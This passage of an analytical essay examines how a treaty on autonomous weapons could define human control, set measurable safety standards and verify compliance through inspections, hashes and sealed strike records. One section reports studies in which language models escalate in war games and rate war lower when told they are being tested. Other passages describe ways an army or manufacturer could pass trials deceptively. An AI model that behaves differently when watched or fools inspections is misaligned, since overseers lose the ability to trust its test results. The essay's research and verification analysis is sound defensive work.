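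Governments were also deliberately vague about whether the measures were compulsory. Israel wanted the text to say that control "can include, where appropriate" the measures listed. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, while the ICRC called them a minimum. The chair introduced the list with a sentence that, as Norway put it, "neither states that the elements are mandatory nor that they are optional", a solution Norway called "quite clever". Pakistan would have preferred a mandatory list but accepted wording that at least did not make the list optional. So the treaty's supporters also chose ambiguity, because they expected a clear answer to go against them.

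According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States itself argued in 2025 that combining judgement and control in a single standard left more room for different interpretations, and that the group should instead spell out existing legal duties and specific measures. The criticism is fair, but it carries less weight if, as Israel says, the United States shared the view that the specific measures were merely possible tools.

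Much of the trouble with the definition therefore came from how hard it is to write, and the group made real progress on it. Governments mostly understood each other's positions on the human role but disagreed. In their exchange, Ireland, Singapore and Norway were quite precise about which weapons would be lawful. Better drafting can distinguish a Harpy from a homing missile more clearly, but governments would still have to decide whether the drone may strike on a road where nobody can call it off.

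### Whether practice can supply the meaning

Governments might not need to define every term precisely in the text of an agreement. The law of war already depends on vague words, above all in the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive" compared with the military advantage. Nobody has put a number on "excessive", but armies train officers to apply it and courts have ruled on it. In 2003, when the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, it asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected.

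Sari makes a similar case for leaving "human judgement and control" undefined if states can't agree on the detail, arguing that a shallow definition would be worse than none because it could push national rules in a bad direction, and that a formula based on what machines do today would soon be outdated. Norway also would have preferred to keep the familiar phrase and build a common understanding of what it means.

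The comparison is limited because outsiders may find poor human judgement harder to detect than a disproportionate attack. They can compare the destruction and deaths from an attack with what the attacker knew, but the only evidence of poor human judgement may be a log file in a command post. Armies also seldom publish their weapons reviews. If nobody outside the army can tell how much a person contributed to a strike, judges will have few cases from which to develop the phrase.

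Proportionality also shows that long practice may produce little agreement. The Lieber Institute's May essay reports that Israel's rules in Gaza permitted up to 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking Hamas target. Many lawyers would call that excessive, so the rule's application is still disputed nearly fifty years after states wrote it into Additional Protocol I. Practice has given officers a method for thinking about civilian harm, but two armies can both follow it and reach very different answers. That may be tolerable in a rule for judging individual attacks, but it is a bigger problem in an arms control agreement, where each side needs to know beforehand what the other has given up.

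States could start building practice without waiting for a battle or a trial. During the September session, UNIDIR held four morning workshops where delegates worked through realistic scenarios with autonomous weapons and discussed whether each use would be lawful. If governments published their answers, others could see whether "control and human judgment" meant the same thing to the United States as to Norway. One scenario could be the drone on the jammed road, with its setting on and a bus approaching.

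## Can a safety standard have a measurable pass mark?

Governments might agree that a drone may strike without human approval on a road where its radio link is jammed, provided it is safe enough. They would then have to define "safe enough" in the agreement. They could use a process standard, which lists what a state must do, such as test the weapon and train its operators, or a performance standard, which sets a result the weapon must achieve, such as fewer than one wrongful strike in 1,000.

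Process standards are much easier to agree on. Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states should carry out "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations", instruct and train operators, and review a weapon again after changes that significantly affect its targeting. They should also reduce unintended bias "as much as possible". No state has to reach a particular score or disclose its results. An army whose drone mistook one bus in five for a troop carrier could satisfy the testing paragraph by running the trials and telling its operators the result, though other paragraphs might still forbid using the drone.

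A rule that only requires trials is still worth having. Trials uncover faults that engineers can fix, and a commander who has seen the results can't easily claim ignorance later. But even if a state complied fully, other governments would learn only that it had held some trials.

### A landmine treaty with numbers in it

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already has one protocol with numerical pass marks. Under *Amended Protocol II*, its 1996 rules on mines, states must design the anti-personnel mines they scatter from a distance so that at most 10% fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A back-up feature must disable most of the rest, so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Many governments have accepted these limits, as the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* lists 106 parties.

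The same annex also requires an anti-personnel mine to give a mine detector a signal at least as strong as 8 grams of iron would. Anyone with one mine and an ordinary detector can check that. Checking the one-in-1,000 limit takes more than a single mine, because the limit describes how thousands of them behave. The protocol doesn't provide inspectors for either rule. Each party polices its own forces, reports to the others and consults them if a problem comes up.

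A limit on wrongful strikes would pose the same difficulty as the one-in-1,000 limit, so it matters how many trials are needed to show that a drone complies.

### How many trials the drone needs

After *n* independent trials without an error, a tester can say with 95% confidence that a drone's true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If an army can stage 20 trials a day, the first test takes about five months and the second about 41 years.

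Those figures assume that nothing goes wrong. In *M85*, a study of an Israeli-made cluster bomblet, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) calculated how the requirement grows when something does. The first two rows below use their figures, and the third applies the same formula.

| Limit | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
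| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

King and colleagues would let a tester who sees an error carry on to the next column, which is a little too generous. A drone exactly on the 1-in-1,000 limit has a 5% chance of passing the first stage, and one extension raises its overall chance to nearly 8%. A manufacturer that could restart the test after each failure would have an even chance of getting this drone through within 14 attempts. A treaty would therefore have to make states declare every trial in advance.

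The test can also reject weapons that meet the standard. A drone that errs once in 10,000 encounters has a tenth of the permitted error rate, but it has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 trials and so failing.

The wording of the limit matters as much as the number. On a busy road, a limit of one error in 1,000 encounters with civilian vehicles could allow far more wrongful strikes than the similar-sounding limit of one wrongful strike in 1,000 strikes. Suppose that the drone passes 1,000 civilian vehicles for every military one. At the error rate the first limit permits, it would hit one civilian vehicle for each military vehicle it found, so half of its strikes would be wrongful, far more than the second limit allows.

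An army could also pass either test by making the drone less likely to attack. The recognition model gives each vehicle a score, and the drone attacks only if the score reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is high enough, the drone never attacks and has a perfect record. The result no longer applies if the army lowers the threshold after the trial, which again requires changing only a single value in a configuration file.

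Testing two mechanisms separately can show a low combined failure rate in fewer trials, provided that the two fail independently. The mine protocol combines a self-destruct mechanism with a back-up, so a manufacturer could show that the first fails at most 10% of the time and the second at most 1%, which takes about 30 and 300 trials without a failure, instead of 3,000. The drone could likewise carry two recognition models and strike only when both agreed. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, rejected this method for software because nobody can safely assume that separately written programs fail independently. Two models trained on similar pictures would probably both misidentify the same unusual bus.

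### The bomblet that passed on gravel

The M85 bomblet shows what can happen to a pass mark outside the test range. It has a self-destruct device, and its makers and several governments said that fewer than 1% would fail to explode. When states began negotiating a cluster munitions treaty in 2007, some wanted to exempt any weapon that met such a limit.

Norway had tested its own stock the year before. Its army fired 9,408 bomblets onto a gently sloping field of sand and gravel, and 104 (1.11%) did not explode. The failure rate depended on the propellant charge, which gunners choose according to how far they mean to shoot. It was 0.92% with the smaller charge, within Norway's 1% limit, but 1.47% with the larger one, which spins the shell faster and strains the bomblets.

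Also in 2006, Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon. King and colleagues later visited the strike sites and counted the bomblets that had failed. At the three sites with good enough data, the failure rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%, about ten times the rate in the Norwegian trial. The Israeli stock was older, and some of it landed in olive groves and loose soil. The hard Norwegian ground had also set off nearly all the bomblets on impact, leaving few for the self-destruct device to destroy. Without the device, the trial's failure rate would have risen only to 1.38%, so the trial had barely tested the feature that was supposed to justify the exemption. Trials of the drone with a working radio link would similarly show little about what it does when the enemy jams the link.

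The study covered only three sites, and its publisher, Norwegian People's Aid, opposed these weapons. But one of the three authors was the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment, and a tenfold gap is hard to explain by the choice of sites. Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* maintains that no newer bomblet has disproved the findings.

Some governments preferred to change what counted as a failure. A German draft would have limited only "dangerous" duds, meaning armed ones. In an example from King and colleagues, 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail to explode in a trial, but only 35 of those are armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the dangerous failure rate is 0.7%, which passes. Norwegian scientists then put 133 supposedly harmless duds in a cement mixer, and 32 of them exploded. A clause about drones would invite similar arguments, such as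 whether a strike on a bus was "wrongful" if the bus was empty or if soldiers had used it that morning.

Even cluster munitions that really fail only 1% of the time can leave many duds, because a limit on the failure rate doesn't limit how often an army uses them. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* estimates that if every cluster munition used over southern Lebanon in 2006 had met the 1% limit, about 40,000 duds would still have been left on the ground.

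In the end, the negotiators of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempted some weapons based on their construction rather than a failure rate. The criteria include how many submunitions a weapon contains and how much each one weighs, which an inspector can check. The nearest equivalent for the drone might be a limit on the size of its warhead, or on its battery and therefore how long it can search. Either would limit the damage the drone can do, though neither concerns how well it recognises a bus.

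### New software, new ground and an enemy who adapts

Retraining the model can invalidate a trial result, just as it can invalidate a legal review. With ordinary software, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one part and retest that part. But retraining a recognition model may change millions of its parameters, and making it better at recognizing snow-covered tanks can make it worse at recognizing school buses. An army that retrained the model every month would in principle have to run 3,000 new trials every month.

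Replaying recorded video is a cheap and sensible way to run the tests. However, developers who see the results each month will adjust the model until it does well on those recordings, and a good score will then be weaker evidence of how it performs on other roads. Somebody has to keep collecting new video and hide it from the developers until the test.

New terrain has a similar effect. In Hansard (2003), the record of the British parliament, a defence minister cites American data in which one rocket system's bomblets failed 5% to 10% of the time, depending on range and ground conditions. Those bomblets are simple mechanical devices. A recognition model also has to cope with unfamiliar vehicles, dust, low sun and the different loads people carry on their car roofs. States could certify the drone only for places like those in the trial, but then they would need a rule for deciding which places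 are alike.

The enemy is a worse problem than the terrain, because an enemy who learns which features the drone looks for can change them. For example, it can cover troop carriers with the painted canvas of market lorries. If the army then lowers its threshold to catch them, the drone will hit more real market lorries. "Representative" trials sample the conditions that the weapon will meet, but the 3/*n* rule doesn't cover a case where the enemy chooses some of those conditions to make the weapon fail. Testers should give a hostile team two weeks and a budget to fool the drone, but this will produce a list of tricks that worked rather than an error rate, and the enemy may later invent better ones.

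In principle, experts could avoid some of these problems by looking inside the model to see what it responds to. Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods for doing this are not yet mature enough to give evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive.

### Aircraft, cars and Europe's AI Act

Civil aviation probably has the most successful strict safety standard, and it doesn't measure how often software fails. Under the rules for large airliners, a fault that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure by the 3/*n* rule, or about 340,000 years on one test rig. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, concluded that testing could not establish such rates for any life-critical software.

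Regulators rely on a process standard instead. The usual one, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical code. Engineers must, for example, trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test every condition that can change a decision. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, explains that a general standard like this can't require a measured failure rate because engineers can measure one only in some cases. As a result, Ashmore adds, a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

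The process works well for aircraft, but only if the written requirements are right. The flight-control software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, did what its specification called for. The process is also hard to apply to the drone, because no engineer can trace an individual number in a trained recognition model to a requirement.

Driverless cars are closer to the drone, since they also have to recognise what is on a road. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, passed 100 million miles without a driver only in 2025. But injuries and airbag deployments are far more common than deaths, so Waymo could show much lower rates of both than human drivers after fewer miles. Since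 2021, American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, so outsiders can make some comparisons themselves.

Europe is trying to write standards for AI in general. Its AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the detail to technical standards. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and most of the standards were still in draft at the start of 2026. The first to go out for public comment was on quality management, which also covers a process. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, then due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027 for most systems. The Act exempts purely military AI, but diplomats could borrow its requirement that providers state a system's accuracy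 in the instructions, which puts a number on record even though the law doesn't set one.

These fields have advantages that arms control lacks. Regulators can ground every aircraft of a type, as they did worldwide with the 737 MAX. Air crash investigators publish their findings, so every manufacturer can learn from them. A military drone's wreckage usually lies in enemy territory, its logs are secret, and no authority has power over both the army that fired it and the army it was fired at. Other drivers also aren't trying to fool a self-driving car, as an enemy would try to fool a weapon.

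Armies could still learn, as carmakers do, from events that are more common than deaths. With autonomous attack switched off, the drone could record every vehicle it would have attacked and what the operator decided. A few months of patrols might yield thousands of realistic encounters at almost no cost. These records would be much better evidence than a staged trial on gravel, although the operator will sometimes be wrong and flights with a working link differ somewhat from the flights that matter, those without one.

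### Language models in war games

A recognition model at least gives answers that are right or wrong, such as whether a vehicle is a bus. Armies are also interested in large language models, which can summarise intelligence and suggest what to do next. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), companies are already building, testing or selling agents based on such models for managing the battlefield. A safety standard for these models might require them not to push users towards war, and researchers have used war games to test whether they do.

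In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, each play all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. Every day each country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and the researchers scored the choices for escalation. All the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The worst model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

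Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, thought the alarm was overdone. They repeated part of the experiment with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Turning down the setting that controls randomness cut its average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. These results are encouraging for an army that wants a cautious adviser but awkward for a treaty, because a few dozen words of instruction can more than halve the score, and a few dozen more could presumably raise it again after the test.

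Newer models reason far better, but their test results still depend heavily on the choice of scenario. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. An examiner who set only games without a deadline would have judged it the most restrained of the three models.

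Across all 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. There were only 21 games, and the deadlines came with different plots, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plot.

A much larger study has more reliable numbers but a simpler format. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, repeating each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. The rate averaged 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States.

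The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model that recommends a nuclear threat one time in five would have an 80% chance of passing a test that runs the question once, and still a 33% chance of passing one that runs it five times.

Gemini's results show how hard it would be to choose what to measure. Of the eight models, it chose no escalation most often, in 58% of answers, but it also chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. It would therefore rank safest under a standard based on typical behaviour and last under one based on the worst behaviour.

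Jensen and colleagues did not mark any answer as correct, because experts disagree about what a state should do in such a crisis. They also warn that some differences between countries may reflect real strategy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use while China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. The governments negotiating a treaty hold these rival doctrines, and they would have to settle such disagreements before they could set a pass mark.

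The language a model reasons in can change its test result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a crisis game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

Finally, models can react to the test itself. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research which found that language models can recognise when a prompt looks like a test rather than real use. Chupilkin had twenty models rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. Half of the time, the prompt began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating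 dropped. One version of Gemini went from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on: the chance of winning mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without it, but civilian casualties mattered most for 12 once it was added. Chupilkin doesn't infer that any model was being deceptive, and real examiners would probably not be so blunt. But if a model can recognise a test, its score may be a poor guide to the advice it gives a general in normal use. Examiners could hide test questions among real ones if the army gave them access. They could also monitor the model at work, but in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the British government's AI Security Institute (2026) reports from its own tests that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

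The small model inside the drone almost certainly can't detect that it is in a trial, but the manufacturer could program the drone to recognize one. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleaner during it. A drone programmed with the coordinates of the test range could similarly behave more safely there.

### No worse than a trained crew

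Some of these difficulties shrink if the standard is comparative. States could require that the drone do no worse than a trained crew facing the same vehicles in the same conditions, rather than fix an error rate. Dust and odd-looking lorries would then make the task harder for both, and nobody would have to defend a particular number of dead civilians as acceptable. Britain has adopted this kind of rule for self-driving cars. Under its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, the safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", or for safer roads overall.

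The number of encounters needed for the comparison depends on how often the crews err. If crews wrongly approve 5% of civilian vehicles and the drone 2%, about 460 encounters for each would usually be enough to show that the drone is better. If crews err once in 1,000 encounters and the drone half as often, the test needs about 37,000 for each. A comparative test is therefore practical where people err often, as a tired operator with three seconds and a blurred picture may well do. For careful crews with time to look, the comparative test is harder to run than the absolute test.

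States would also disagree about which crew to use for comparison. A state could help its drone pass by comparing it with conscripts using a bad screen. Police and insurers have decades of records on how ordinary people drive, but there is no comparable public record of how often soldiers misidentify vehicles, and armies that have such data keep it secret. States would need to agree on a reference crew with set training, equipment and time to decide. This would be tedious, but military engineers from rival countries could do much of the work without revealing anything about their own weapons.

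Even with equal error rates, a drone and a human crew would not be equally dangerous. Different crews make different mistakes, and after a terrible one the others hear about it and take more care. Drones running the same software all have the same blind spots, so if the model can't recognise one country's school buses, ten thousand drones may attack them on the same morning. A clause that compares drones with crews would therefore also need to limit how many drones may run one version of the software before it has some record in the field, and to require that all of them be stopped after a serious error.

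## Can outsiders check what a weapon's AI can do and what it did?

A limit on how many drones may run one version of the software works only if outsiders can find out which version each drone runs. A ban on unapproved strikes is harder to check, because outsiders have to know whether a particular drone was set to strike without approval when it hit a particular lorry. Finding an autonomous weapon in a depot proves little, because the weapon may be lawful. Armies already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under supervision, though they are loosening those limits (ICRC, 2026).

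Researchers have proposed checking the weapon before it leaves the depot and the strike after it happens. The Oxford report on verification rated rules on weapons as hard to verify even after years of work.

### Opening only the part that fires

Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors could rule out autonomous attack without reading all of a drone's code. A drone consists of subsystems for navigation, communications, targeting, firing and so on, and a ban on unapproved strikes mainly concerns the one that fires. The army would open that subsystem to inspectors as a "verification zone" and keep the rest closed, including the operating system. Since a forbidden program could sit in any closed part, inspectors would assume that all of them contain AI and trace where the firing subsystem gets its commands.

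Inspectors of the hypothetical drone would open the mechanism that releases the munition and find two inputs, one from the radio receiver and the other from the main computer, which runs the recognition model. Because the main computer is closed to them, they would have to assume that the model can order a release, and the drone would fail the inspection.

The army could then cut the connection to the main computer. It could also install what Mittelsteadt calls a checkpoint, a short program that accepts only certain commands from certain senders. The main computer might still send the target's coordinates, but the order to fire would need a code from an operator's console. Mittelsteadt expects such a program to be simple enough for an inspector to understand completely.

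The inspectors would have seen some wiring and a little code, and learned nothing about how the model recognises a troop carrier. From that, they could say that the drone cannot release its munition on the model's command alone. This is a strong result because the setting would no longer have any effect. However, the operator's code would have to stay with the operator, and the check would not show who or what is using the console.

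The method also suits some drones better than others. The hypothetical drone carries a munition and can fly home, so its steering and its weapon are separate. Many attack drones simply fly into the target, so the steering is part of the weapon and the model has to control it in the last seconds. A checkpoint could instead guard the fuse, keeping the warhead inert until an operator armed it. But an operator could arm it before the drone had found anything, which would satisfy the checkpoint without the operator choosing a target.

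Current weapons are not built this way. Mittelsteadt concedes that their subsystems are often too interconnected to separate, that a checkpoint could slow them down, and that openness brings some risk of hacking. He expects armies to make the changes gradually as they develop new systems, and compares the effort to destroying chemical weapons, which the United States finished in 2023 under a convention it joined in 1997. His proposals are still only designs, and he describes them as "a list of possibilities, not answers".

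### Looking for AI chips

Reading code takes time, so Mittelsteadt also proposes that the inspector first do a quick check for AI chips. If the firing subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it.

He based this partly on a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that within five years 70% of the chips in AI systems would be types made only for AI, rather than general-purpose processors. Inspectors could then recognise most systems with AI by their chips. Counted from his paper, the five years ended in February 2026.

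AI has moved to specialised circuits, as the forecast predicted, but this hasn't made AI hardware easier to spot. Makers of phones and laptops now put AI circuits inside the main processor, so there may be no separate chip to find. Many drones and robots that do have a separate AI computer use small modules built around graphics processors, which also have other uses. Almost any drone with a good camera now contains hardware that can run AI.

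The check is useless for the hypothetical drone because the drone carries an AI chip for a lawful purpose, showing an operator the vehicles it has found.

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, accepts that the presence of an AI chip proves little but thinks its absence would be strong evidence that a weapon lacks autonomous capabilities. This seems too confident. Mittelsteadt warns that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone, and the Harpy, which hunts radars autonomously, was designed in the 1980s. The absence of a chip is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a large weapon cannot quickly recognise many kinds of object in live video.

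### Hashes and the software update problem

Once inspectors have approved code, they can record its cryptographic hash and compare it with a hash taken on their next visit. Hash functions are the most thoroughly tested tools in this field, and software companies use them every day.

A matching hash shows that the files are the ones the inspectors approved, but not what the drone ran between the approval and the check. A state can change a device into a forbidden configuration after it has been verified, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) expect inspections to remain "a weak solution" until this problem is solved.

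The problem is harder with the hypothetical drone, because its setting is a value in a configuration file. Such files also hold the map boundary and the timer, which change with every mission. The army could therefore reasonably argue for leaving these files out of the hash, and the inspectors' record would then omit the setting.

Inspecting a random sample of weapons can reveal altered software only if that software is still installed. If an army has altered the software on 50 of its 1,000 drones, an inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the army restores the approved software the day before the inspection, the chance is zero, even if the inspector checks all 1,000. Unannounced visits would help, as would a permanent record, kept on the chip, of every model it has loaded, which Harack and colleagues discuss as a future technology.

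Mittelsteadt proposes attaching a device to the drone to hash its software periodically and broadcast the result, though he calls the device "theoretical". It would have to hash the software that was actually running, and broadcasting from a drone on patrol helps the enemy find it. Legitimate updates would also change the hash, so if an army retrained its model every month, the verifier would have to approve each new version before it could tell an improvement from a violation.

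He also considers scrambling the code so that inspectors could keep a working copy without understanding it. But the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, estimated that an expert could undo the best methods then available in about a day.

### A sensor for stray radiation

Electronic circuits give off faint electromagnetic radiation as they run, and the pattern depends on the code. Mittelsteadt proposes attaching a sensor to a drone and recording its patterns while it runs the approved software. The sensor could later detect an unfamiliar pattern without reading the code, and would alert inspectors to come and examine the drone.

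His evidence is a DARPA-funded study in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. He concludes from this that the sensor could detect violations with "certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". That doesn't follow, because he gives no false-alarm rate, and even a low rate could produce many false alarms in a large fleet.

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each sensor makes one check a day and detects 99% of altered drones. The false-alarm rates in the table are assumptions.

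| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms a day if every drone complies | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real if five drones are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 18,250 | 9% |
| 1% | 10 | 3,650 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 365 | 83% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, inspectors would have to investigate ten alarms a day even if the army had done nothing wrong. If the army had altered five drones, two out of three alarms would be false.

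Inspectors could wait for two alarms in a row from the same drone. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them from ten a day to one every ten days. But several of the causes Mittelsteadt lists would persist from one alarm to the next. Circuits change their emissions as they wear out, so an old drone might set off its sensor every morning. Power lines and jamming equipment can also disturb the measurement, and a jammer near the front could trigger hundreds of sensors at once.

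The detection rate may not apply here either, because malicious software adds new code, whereas the setting activates code already in the drone. If the inspectors recorded only flights with the setting off, the sensor would react only when the drone lost its link and began to hunt. The drone would then already be over enemy territory and out of contact. Retraining the model may be even harder to detect. A new model of the same design performs the same operations in the same order on different numbers, so its radiation could look much like the old one's.

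Mittelsteadt recognises that researchers would have to study how well the method works on machine learning. Harack and colleagues mention it only as a very speculative way to identify a weapon's software, and more speculative still if the owner is trying to deceive the verifier.

### Four things a state could try to prove

Harack and colleagues arrange the options by what the inspected state would have to prove. The table applies their four kinds of proof to the hypothetical drone.

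| What the state would prove | Evidence about the drone | How ready the method is, in their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI control is limited | Design documents, and a demonstration that the model cannot release the munition | Technically possible |
| The hardware is insufficient for autonomy | Processing power, memory, internal bandwidth and power supply | Technically possible |
| The approved model is installed | A fingerprint of the model, produced by the drone's own chip | Speculative; perhaps several years of focused work |
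| The drone's use complied with the rules | Rules built into the chip, or logs that a neutral body examines later | Rules on the chip are highly speculative; logs need no speculative technology |

They doubt that armies would accept even the methods that are technically possible, because an adversary could exploit almost any detail of a weapon's design.

Proof that AI control is limited has the same weakness as Mittelsteadt's checkpoint. An army could connect the drone by radio to a program on the ground that approves every strike. The drone would pass inspection because its own model could not fire, but no person would be deciding on the strikes. Harack and colleagues reply that such a drone has to stay in contact with the ground, which limits its range and independence. This reply works well for the setting, which the army wanted for flights where the enemy jams the radio. It works less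 well for drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them, which both sides use in Ukraine because nobody can jam the cable. A program could also still approve thousands of strikes wherever the link works.

Proving that a drone lacks the hardware to attack on its own is difficult for a different reason. Recognising a vehicle takes a fair amount of computation, but deciding to attack it takes almost none, because the drone only has to compare a score with a threshold and detect that the link to its operator is down. Any drone that can find vehicles for its operator therefore has all the hardware it needs to attack them without the operator.

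The army could instead move the recognition model to the operator's console and leave the drone with a camera, a radio and a weak processor. The drone could then no longer pick out a lorry after losing its link, and a later software update could not restore that ability. Few other changes would make the hypothetical drone incapable of the forbidden act. The processor would have to be very weak, because YOLOv8n, a popular small model for finding objects in pictures, needs only roughly 9 billion operations per image, and a hobbyist's computer that costs about $100 can manage that several times a second. The drone would also have to send good video over a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam.

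To prove that the approved model is installed, the two sides would load it in a facility that both had checked. In the least speculative version, the drone's chip encrypts the model with a key that exists only in that chip, then produces a fingerprint of the result. An inspector could ask for the fingerprint again years later, perhaps even from wreckage, without seeing the model. A stricter version would solve the software update problem by permanently tying the chip to one model, but an army would be unlikely to agree to this because it might need to update the model, for example if an enemy repainted its troop carriers.

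Even a working fingerprint would not show whether this drone was set to strike on its own unless it covered the configuration file. The model is the same whether the setting is on or off, so an inspector could confirm that every drone in the fleet carried the approved model even if all of them had the setting turned on.

Rules built into the chip have a civilian precedent in consumer satellite-navigation receivers, which must shut down above certain speeds and altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. The drone's chip could likewise block the munition's release unless there is a live link. However, more complicated rules would take computing power that the drone needs for other things, and the owner's engineers could study them to find ways around them. Soldiers also dislike weapons that may switch themselves off.

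### A sealed record of every strike

None of these methods can easily prove that a drone will never strike by itself. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) suggests that an army could instead show that a person controlled each attack, since it may be impractical to show that a weapon has no autonomous mode. Producing evidence that something happened is easier than proving that something could not happen.

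Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, had already described how this might work. Their method uses hashes in much the same way as the later proposals for data centres. For the hypothetical drone, it would go like this:

1. The drone sends its picture to the console. The console records the picture, the commands, a view of the operator's hands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
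2. The operator approves the strike. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open for anyone to study, hashes the recording and adds the time.
3. A second glass box on the drone notes when the munition leaves. The console sends its hash to this box immediately after the attack, to show that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits and check that the boxes work. The army keeps the recordings.
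5. If a strike later looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the recording and checks it against the hash.

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) proposes random checks as well as checks prompted by suspicion. Altmann expects the army to hand over the data after some months, probably not much more than a year. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station beforehand.

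Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. Rough arithmetic supports this. Thirty seconds of two ordinary video streams take up about 40 megabytes, so recordings of a million strikes would fit on two large hard drives. A million hashes would take up 32 megabytes, less than a single recording. Harack and colleagues are more cautious about weapons that patrol alone for months and would have to store everything on board.

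The records would show whether somebody pressed a button, how clear the picture was and how long the operator looked at it. This is useful evidence about human judgement, and few other methods provide any. Gubrud and Altmann say the commander must hold fire unless able to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's recognition of the target. A recording of a blurred shape that the operator approved after two seconds would be enough to show a breach of that standard.

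But a hash shows only that nobody has changed a recording since the glass box sealed it, so the scheme includes two boxes, two clocks and regular inspections to help check that the recording was genuine to begin with.

The larger gap concerns strikes that leave no recording. If the drone attacks by itself, there is no approval to record, so the organisation could draw hashes at random for years without finding the violation. It would have to work from a list of destroyed vehicles and ask for the record of each strike, which requires learning of the strike from somebody else and knowing whose weapon was responsible. If a registered drone returned, its own box would show a release without a matching approval, but this check would not catch an unregistered drone.

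Jamming would also make some strikes that an operator approved look unapproved. Suppose the operator approves a strike and the link fails a second later. The console has a record of the approval, but its hash never reaches the drone, so nothing proves that the two were in contact. In a war with heavy jamming, this could happen every day. A better design would send the hash with the approval and prevent the drone from releasing the munition until the hash is stored on board. Even then, shells will destroy some consoles and their recordings, so a treaty would need a rule on how many records a compliant army may be missing.

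Harack and colleagues worry mainly about who would judge the recordings. Software might do it without showing them to anyone, but somebody would first have to turn the legal rules into tests that a computer can apply. Human reviewers would inevitably learn things about the army unrelated to the treaty. Harack and colleagues also refer readers to *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a short briefing from the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), for further concerns about logging and about the technical and operational difficulty of demonstrating human control.

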